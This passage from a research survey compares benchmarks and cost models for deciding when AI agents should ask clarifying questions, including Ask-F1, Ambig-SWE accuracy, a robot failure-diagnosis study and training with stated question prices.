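| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.3 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.9 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 52.8 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the highest net gain at all three penalties for asking (1, 5 and 20 points), partly because it had the lowest score without asking. By whole-run score, it ranked third at 1 point and fourth at 5 and 20, while Opus 4.5 ranked first at all three.

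The effect also appears on SWE-Bench Pro. Without asking, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the unclear tasks in at least one of three attempts, and being able to ask did not raise that figure. Asking raised GPT-5.2 from 69% to 91%, but the first 10 points of that gain only brought it level with Sonnet 4.5 working alone. On the 31 outcome-critical tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking and GPT-5.2 solved none.

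GPT-5.2 still finished ahead of Sonnet 4.5, so its questions were useful. By average score rather than best of three, it led 70.4 to 68.1, but it asked 0.96 questions per run compared with Sonnet 4.5's 0.11. Sonnet 4.5 is the better choice if each question is penalized by more than about 2.7 points.

Weak agents also ask for things they could look up. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user gave DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B the locations of the files to change on about 30% of bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 12%. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13.2% of the bugs where it had the locations and 4.6% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67.2% and 60.8%. These are different sets of bugs, so the gaps only roughly measure how much the locations helped.

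A weak agent may gain little from an answer, because it still has to act on the information. Llama 3.1 70B solved 6.3% of bugs when given their locations and 4.3% without them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the largest gap, solving 59.5% with the locations and 37.9% without them. Credit per question is probably highest for agents that are poor at finding information but good at using it.

### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench instead scores the questions themselves. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, had annotators plant 1,131 information gaps in 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries in SQL. Each task has three to five gaps, which may be missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. Agents usually have to start work before they can notice the gaps. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the text of the SQL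 tasks and could not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

A language model plays the human. It gives the missing information if a question targets one of the planted gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing information.

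Ask-F1 combines the share of an agent's questions that were relevant with the share of gaps that it closed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps closed}}{\text{all gaps}}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and closes four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Ask-F1 therefore penalizes an agent for asking about everything, unlike the ask rate.

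The table gives the results for four models. "Passed" is the percentage of tasks that the model solved in at least one of three attempts when it could ask.

| Model | Questions per repair task | Ask-F1, repairs | Passed, repairs | Questions per SQL task | Ask-F1, SQL | Passed, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 33.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 35.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 17.3 |
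| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 41.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 44.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 29.9 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 57.5 | 39.3 |

On SQL tasks, ranking the models by Ask-F1 or by pass rate gives the same order. That order holds for penalties of up to about 3.7 points per question, above which GPT-5.4 overtakes Gemini. Ranking by number of questions gives a different order, with Gemini first.

On repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the most, had the lowest Ask-F1 and passed the most tasks. It has the highest net score if the penalty per question is below about 2 points. With a larger penalty, an agent that never asked would score higher than all four models, so these models' questions were worth answering only if a finished repair was worth more than about 50 answers. The pass rates are for the best of three attempts, so a user who had to answer in every attempt would need a finished repair to be worth about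 150 answers. Claude's lead over Gemini is only about six tasks out of 150.

The two models closed almost the same share of the gaps in the repair tasks, 35% for Claude and 36% for Gemini. Claude may have passed more tasks because the gaps it closed were concentrated in fewer tasks. Passing a task requires closing every gap in it, so an agent that closes three out of four still fails. Suppose one agent closes every gap in half of its tasks and none in the rest, while another closes half the gaps in every task, and neither asks an irrelevant question. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but the first can pass half its tasks and the second can't pass any.

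Ask-F1 also gives every gap the same weight. This is defensible in HiL-Bench, where any open gap makes the agent fail, but not where mistakes differ in severity. If each unclear request in the four-agent example counts as one gap, agent C has the highest Ask-F1 at 75%, followed by A at 67%, B at 57% and D at 0%. Yet C has the lowest net value of the four when a question takes 3 minutes. C scores higher than B on Ask-F1 because it closes 30 gaps and B closes only 20, even though C's are trivial and B's are dangerous.

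Ask-F1 has no stated price for a question, but it has a hidden one. If each relevant question closes a different gap, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2H}{Q + B}$$

where $H$ is the number of gaps closed, $Q$ the number of questions and $B$ the number of gaps. One more question raises the expected score only if its chance of closing a gap is more than half the current Ask-F1. An agent scoring 20% should therefore ask anything with more than a 10% chance of being relevant, while an agent scoring 60% needs more than 30%. That standard depends on how well the agent has done so far. It doesn't depend on how busy the user is or on what a mistake would do.

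The closest thing to an explicit penalty for asking in HiL-Bench is in a training experiment. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 for each relevant question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, then added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Relevant questions also take up the user's time, but the reward includes no deduction for that.

Ask-F1 can still be more informative than the pass rate. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 21.0% and 20.3% of tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%. Scale Labs says GLM-5.1 asks fewer questions and uses the answers more efficiently, but the precision and recall it reports imply that GLM-5.1 asked about 7 questions per task and Gemini fewer than 5. Net value also favors Gemini if each question deducts more than about 0.3 percentage points from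 the pass rate.

The same calculation shows the ratio problem in real results. GPT-5.5 passed 29% of tasks and asked about 3.8 questions per task, while Kimi K2.6 passed 15% and asked about 1.8. Kimi K2.6 passed more tasks per question, but GPT-5.5 has the higher net value unless the penalty per question is more than about 7 points.

### Detecting missing information in *Ambig-SWE*

*Ambig-SWE* scores the decision to ask as a yes-or-no judgment. Asking about a full bug report is an error, and so is failing to ask about a shortened one. Accuracy is the share of reports on which the agent decides correctly. The researchers tried three prompts that encouraged asking to different degrees.

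The table shows four results. The ask rate is calculated from the two error rates, on the assumption that half the reports were summaries.

| Model and strength of encouragement | Ask rate (%) | Asked about a full report (%) | Failed to ask about a summary (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 42.5 | 3 | 18 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 57.5 | 24 | 9 | 84 |
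| DeepSeek-V2, neutral | 49.5 | 30 | 31 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neutral | 44.5 | 46 | 57 | 48 |

A perfect agent would ask a question on about half the reports. DeepSeek-V2 asked at almost exactly that rate and still made the wrong decision on three reports in ten. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B asked almost equally often, but one was nearly always right and the other was right slightly less than half the time.

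Accuracy is a much better measure than the ask rate, but it weighs needless and missed questions equally. For every 100 full reports and 100 summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 asked 3 needless questions and missed 18 useful ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked 24 needless questions and missed 9. If a missed question does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as a needless one, the older model did better despite its lower accuracy. Missed questions probably do that much damage when a bug takes an hour to fix and a question takes a minute to answer.

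The test also counts only questions asked in the agent's first three turns, on the grounds that models rarely recover if they haven't engaged by then. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would count as having missed the problem. Yet the researchers attribute Claude's efficient questioning to exploring the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find there. In their separate test of question quality, Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per bug and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0.

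The paper's figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear whether Qwen 3 Coder or Claude Sonnet 4 has the higher net value. The text appears to give success rates of 46% for Qwen and 41.8% for Claude, which would put Qwen ahead if the penalty per question were below about 2 points. The success rates in the table on file locations average about 55% for Qwen and 62% for Claude, which would put Claude ahead at any penalty.

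### Direct comparisons

Very little published work ranks the same agents both by how often they ask and by net value, so most of the comparisons above combine figures from papers that did not include a penalty for asking.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It tests eight models in four areas of customer service and limits the number of questions, which separates how often agents ask from how well they ask. Its measure of the user's burden adds a penalty for questions that another language model judges hard to read or not worth asking. When people judged which of two conversations with the same number of questions took more effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the measure picks up some of the burden that a count misses.

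At the same burden, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much reward from their questions as the others, but ranking them by burden would have given them all the same rank. The weak-agent effect could explain part of this difference, since the reward gained from questions depends on how well each model does without them.

Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. That reward includes whatever the agents would have earned without asking, so they may have lost a larger share of the value the questions added. If an agent could earn 80% of its full reward without any questions, keeping 90% would mean losing half of that added value.

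Other recent tests also use scores that penalize questions, but comparing the rankings is not their main subject. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies web agents that learn a user's preferences over many tasks. Its primary measure is net utility, which is the results achieved minus penalties for questions and risk. It also reports the number of questions and the utility per question, so readers can see where the rankings differ. In *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that help people with everyday tasks, the score falls as the robot asks more questions per step, so a robot that asks more scores higher only if its help improves enough.

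*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores a whole conversation by whether the assistant identified what the user wanted, then subtracts penalties and an amount based on the length of the assistant's messages. That amount is easy to calculate, but a short question can take the user much longer to answer than a long one.

Studies that only compare ask rates with success rates are harder to interpret. Gulati and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 while asking less because of the quality and selectivity of its questions. But they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific and actionable and Claude's as broader, so better questions probably don't explain Claude's lead.

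## Do models ask less when questions cost more?

The comparisons above keep each agent's behaviour fixed and change only the penalty for asking a question, so an agent that asks often scores well only when the penalty is low. An agent that adjusted how often it asked could score well at every penalty. A tester can check for this by stating the penalty in the agent's instructions, running the same tasks at several penalties, and measuring whether the ask rate falls as the penalty rises.

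The tester also needs to know how far the ask rate should fall. That comes from the reference policy, the rule for asking or acting that costs least given the stated prices and the agent's measured accuracy. The agent's regret is the cost it actually incurred minus the cost of the reference policy. (Plaut and colleagues use the word for a difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe.)

Regret weights mistakes by their consequences. In the version of the folder example where the agent's only alternative to asking is to delete, a perfect answer is worth 60 minutes. Deleting without asking has an average regret of 59 minutes if a question takes 1 minute, and 5 minutes if it takes 55. An error count would record one missed question in both cases.

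### A robot that can ask what went wrong

Pathak and Krishna tested this in September 2026 with a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task. They caused each failure themselves, for example by weakening the grip or hiding the object, so they knew the true cause. A model looked at frames from the robot's camera and either named a cause, which triggered the matching repair, or asked a person one question first.

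Costs are in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and naming a wrong cause 5% of the time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's own diagnosis is right. Acting on it costs 1 with probability $p$ and 11 otherwise, which averages $11 - 10p$. If the model asks, it pays the price $c$ and then 1 after a correct reply or 11 after a wrong one. After an unhelpful reply it falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is

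$$c + 0.8(1) + 0.15(11 - 10p) + 0.05(11) = c + 3 - 1.5p$$

With $c = 3$, acting and asking cost the same when $11 - 10p = 6 - 1.5p$, so $p = 5/8.5$, or 0.588. The model should ask if its accuracy $p$ is lower than that. For any $c$, the threshold is $(8 - c)/8.5$. The table uses this threshold for a model that is right 32% of the time, as most of the tested models were on grasp failures, where the object slips out of the gripper.

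| Price of a question | Ask if accuracy is below | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.8 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 6 | 0.24 | 7.8 | 8.5 | Act |
| 10 | Never ask | 7.8 | 12.5 | Act |

The paper calls the price change fourfold, but the four prices range from 1 to 10, a tenfold difference. The model in the table should switch from asking to acting at a price of about 5.3.

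Imperfect replies change the threshold. If the person were always right, the threshold at a price of 3 would be 0.7, from the general formula 1 − c/L. The equations also assume that the model accepts whatever cause the person names. Under that assumption, a model that is right more than 94% of the time should not ask even when the question is free, because accepting the person's answers would make it wrong more often. An ideal reasoner would instead weigh the reply against its own diagnosis.

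### How the six models responded

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The table shows the results on grasp failures when the prompt stated the costs.

| Model | Ask rate at price 3 | Ask rate at price 10 | Regret at price 3 | Regret at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
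| Pixtral-12B | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86% | 77% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 86% | 86% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked in every episode at all four prices. InternVL3 came closest to adjusting to the price. On grasp failures, it asked in 97% of episodes at a price of 1 and 77% at a price of 10, where it should have stopped asking altogether. On detection failures, where the robot can't find the object, it asked in at most 6% of episodes, although its measured accuracy was lower there than on grasp failures (20% against 32%).

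Llama asked on 19–29% of episodes whatever the price. Its regret was highest when the price was low, reaching 5.05 per episode at a price of 1. At a price of 10, it had the lowest regret of any model on grasp failures, because rarely asking is close to the right policy there. Testing only at that price would have made Llama seem to have the best judgment.

Cosmos-Reason2's ask rate changed with the wording of the prompt. On grasp failures it asked in 46% of episodes when the prompt mentioned no costs and in 86% when the prompt stated them. A third prompt gave the model the calculated threshold and told it to ask exactly when its confidence was below that threshold. The ask rate then fell to 11%, because the model always rated its confidence at 100. Each rate was the same whether a question cost 3 or 10.

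Regret also includes mistakes made after the reply. At a price of 3, Pixtral made the same decision as the reference policy on every grasp failure and still had the highest regret of the six. Its costs imply that it chose the right repair only 49% of the time after asking, while following the person's replies would have been right about 84% of the time. A tester who wants to score only the decision whether to ask should use the expected cost of the option the model chose, regardless of how well the model carried it out.

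The test set had only 35 or 36 episodes per failure type, and most regret figures have margins of error between 1 and 2. The reference policy also depends on accuracy measured over 25 episodes. If a model gets 8 of 25 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%, which puts the break-even price between about 3.6 and 6.5. It is therefore unclear whether that model should ask at a price of 6, but it should clearly ask at 1 and 3 and act at 10. The models that ignored the price did so across the whole range from 1 to 10, so the main finding holds whichever choice is right at 6.

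It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The models have only 7 to 16 billion parameters, the robot is simulated, and the researchers chose the prices and put them in the prompt. Nobody has run this test on a frontier model.

### Can confidence pick out the mistakes?

The reference policy uses one accuracy figure for each failure type, so for a given type it either always asks or never asks. A model that could identify its wrong diagnoses could do better by asking only about those. At a question price of 3 and an accuracy of 32%, this would cost 4.4 per failure, compared with 5.5 for always asking.

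Pathak and Krishna recorded confidence in three ways: the model's own rating from 0 to 100, the probability it assigned to its chosen option, and how often it gave the same answer over five runs. Qwen rated its confidence at 50 on every grasp failure. Cosmos-Reason2 rated its confidence at 100 on every one, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined.

They then used each model's best confidence measure to decide which episodes to ask about. This captured none of the saving available from perfect self-knowledge for Qwen, InternVL3 and Llama, and 8% of it for Cosmos-Reason2. Pixtral's internal probabilities captured 56%, but its stated confidence captured none.

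This was a hard test of whether confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models were nearly always wrong. A fairer test gave them the robot's force readings as ten lines of text. Four of the six models then reached accuracies of 46–54%, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause. Stated confidence still didn't help identify the correct answers, and Pixtral tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

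The reference policy also changed when Pathak and Krishna let the models consult the force readings at a cost of 0.5. Consulting the readings became the best choice for four of the six models once a question cost 6 or more. A model might ask a person only because it has no lower-cost source of the same information.

### Answers in ordinary words

In the main test, the scripted person described the cause in the words of the model's answer options. Pathak and Krishna replayed the replies with the same information phrased indirectly, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" for a slippery object. Accuracy after asking fell from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano and from 79% to 54% for Qwen. Cosmos-Reason2 and Llama lost 3 and 6 points, which could be due to chance.

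These drops are large enough to change whether the model should ask. Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy without help averaged about 36% over the two failure types. The penalty for a wrong repair is 10 retries more than for a right one, so each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1 retries. Asking is therefore worth about 4.1 retries when the person uses the model's vocabulary and 1.2 when they don't. If the penalty for asking is 3 retries, Cosmos3-Nano should ask in the first case and act in the second.

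The script also ignored what the model asked, so these figures don't measure the quality of its questions. Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 both asked narrow questions. Neither ever asked what went wrong, and most of their questions tried to confirm a cause they already favoured.

### Asking when it can only lose

Identifying a wasteful question in the robot study requires an estimate of each model's accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by including a condition in which asking always scores worse than answering. A model either answers a multiple-choice question itself or consults an expert whose accuracy is stated. A correct answer from either source earns 1 point, and consulting deducts a waiting cost of up to 1.5 points. At the maximum waiting cost, even a correct expert answer scores −0.5, while a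 wrong answer from the model scores 0.

Seven open models answered 2,291 questions at six waiting costs, three levels of expert accuracy and three fixed fees. At the highest waiting cost, all seven still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of trials. When the waiting cost rose from 0 to 0.1, four of them asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often, although the reference policy would have cut asking by 10 to 16 points.

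Mentioning a wait seems to remind models that they can ask. When You et al. deducted nothing for asking but told the models that the expert replies after 0 seconds, five of the seven models asked more often, one by 23 percentage points. The expert's reliability also had little effect. Raising it from 60% to 95% when asking carried no penalty should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points, but the largest increase was under 6.

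The models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but given an accuracy and a cost, they chose the higher-scoring action only 58.5–69% of the time (chance is 50%). Giving them both expected scores raised this to 83–99.7%. However, when You and colleagues put a table of such scores into the prompt for real science questions, the accuracy of the three models' own answers fell by 6 to 36 points.

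These models asked more often when they were less likely to be right, which seems to contradict the robot study. But You and colleagues measured confidence from the models' internal probabilities and adjusted it using separate questions, and their models knew many of the answers. Their results suggest that a model's confidence can influence whether it asks even when the price has almost no effect.

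A shorter version of the test covered 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the price that guaranteed a loss, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those clearly asked more than half the time. The other 18 may not have made this mistake. The seven main models answered with their reasoning mode off, and You and colleagues read the decision from the first piece of text.

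### Models that reason before deciding

Reasoning makes a large difference in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026). The models predict a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. The prompt states how accurate the prediction is likely to be. When a mistake costs four times as much as handing the case over, a model should hand it over whenever that accuracy is below 75%.

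With little or no reasoning and no stated cost, GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases. Stating the cost ratio raised this to 75.8%, and adding more reasoning raised it to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B started at 62.0% and barely changed with the stated ratio alone (63.9%) or more reasoning alone (61.9%), but the two together raised it to 78.8%. The reasoning results come from only 50 cases per condition, but gains of 17 to 22 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The prompts stated only one cost ratio, so these results don't fully test whether models ask less when questions cost more.

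When no cost was stated, the models' decisions implied very different costs for asking. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the accuracy was 53%, which is the right threshold if a mistake costs about twice as much as asking. GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, which is right if a mistake costs 11 times as much. A developer who swaps one model for the other changes the effective cost of a question without meaning to.

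Zhang tested frontier agents from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, but didn't set a numerical price for questions. Telling eight models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16%. Dong and colleagues' controller is designed to respond to price, but Zhang's adapted version didn't reduce the burden at all. Only a hard limit on the number of questions reliably reduced it. Limits of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that questions had added, so they also blocked many questions worth asking.

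### Training with a price

Developers can also train a model to respond to a stated penalty for asking. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B on ambiguous questions with the penalty in the prompt. The model's reward was the accuracy of its final answer, from 0 to 100, minus the stated penalty for each clarifying question and a smaller one for each word. The table compares its ask rate with those of two stronger models that received only the prompt, without this training.

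| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when questions were expensive as when they were free. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the cost rose, but its ask rate fell much less than the trained model's. The trained model's ask rate also fell smoothly at costs not used in training.

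A model can correctly ask less often as the price of a question rises and still drop the wrong questions. To check for this, Berant and colleagues worked out whether the best choice for each request changed when the price rose from 0 to 20. The trained model made 45% of the changes it should have made, and 49% of its changes were right. The figures for the same model with only a prompt were 3% and 2%.

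You et al. also trained three models on varying prices, which cut regret by 59–87%. Much of that reduction may not come from learning to use the prices. In a control run with Qwen3-4B, they mismatched the prices in the prompts with the correct decisions, so the model could not learn to use them. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the same method was used with matched prices, presumably because it learned a better fixed habit. Training with matched prices also made decisions less consistent between cases with the same expected score for consulting, such as a 90% reliable expert at a cost of 0.2 and an 80% reliable one at 0.1.

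A model can ask less when the price rises and still achieve less for what it spends. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a policy decides when a software agent should consult a stronger model. Raising the price of a consultation from 0.10 to 0.50 cut consultations from 2.78 to 1.55 per task. Total spending fell by a quarter, but the success rate fell by 39%, from 48% to 29.3%.

### Setting the decision from outside

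Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the model's confidence to decide whether it asks or acts. Before deployment, developers would stage failures of each type and measure how often the model diagnoses them correctly. They would then set costs for a repair, a wrong repair and a question, and calculate a threshold for each failure type. The rule has to operate outside the model, because Qwen asked in every episode even with the threshold in its prompt.

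The best support for this comes from You and colleagues. In a separate test, eight small models answered trivia questions or consulted a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. An external rule that compared each model's confidence with the expected score for consulting earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. A simpler rule that used one measured accuracy figure per model did just as well.

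The accuracy figure doesn't have to be exact. In the robot study, the loss from picking the wrong option is 8.5 retries times the difference between the true accuracy and the threshold. If a model is right 65% of the time but a small test puts it at 55%, it will ask needlessly and lose only about 0.5 retries per failure.

Grouping unlike tasks together does more damage. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. Its average accuracy is 60%, just above the 58.8% threshold, so it always acts, at a cost of 5.0 per task. Acting on the easy tasks and asking on the hard ones would cost about 3.6. It is easy to divide tasks this way for a robot with a short list of known failures. It is not easy for an office agent that can receive any request, and to score that agent's guesses, the tester would also need to know what each user meant.

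The rule also needs a cost for asking the question and a loss for making a mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the time reviewers spend by their hourly rate. That works for people whose job is to answer, but not for a user in the middle of other work. In the folder request, different mistakes would need different losses. Pathak and Krishna suggest a table with a separate loss for each combination of true cause and attempted repair.

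The reliability of the answers has to be measured with real users, because Cosmos3-Nano's results changed so much with the phrasing. All of these measurements also go out of date, so Pathak and Krishna recommend repeating them whenever the model, the environment or the costs change. For agents built on commercial models, that could mean every few months.
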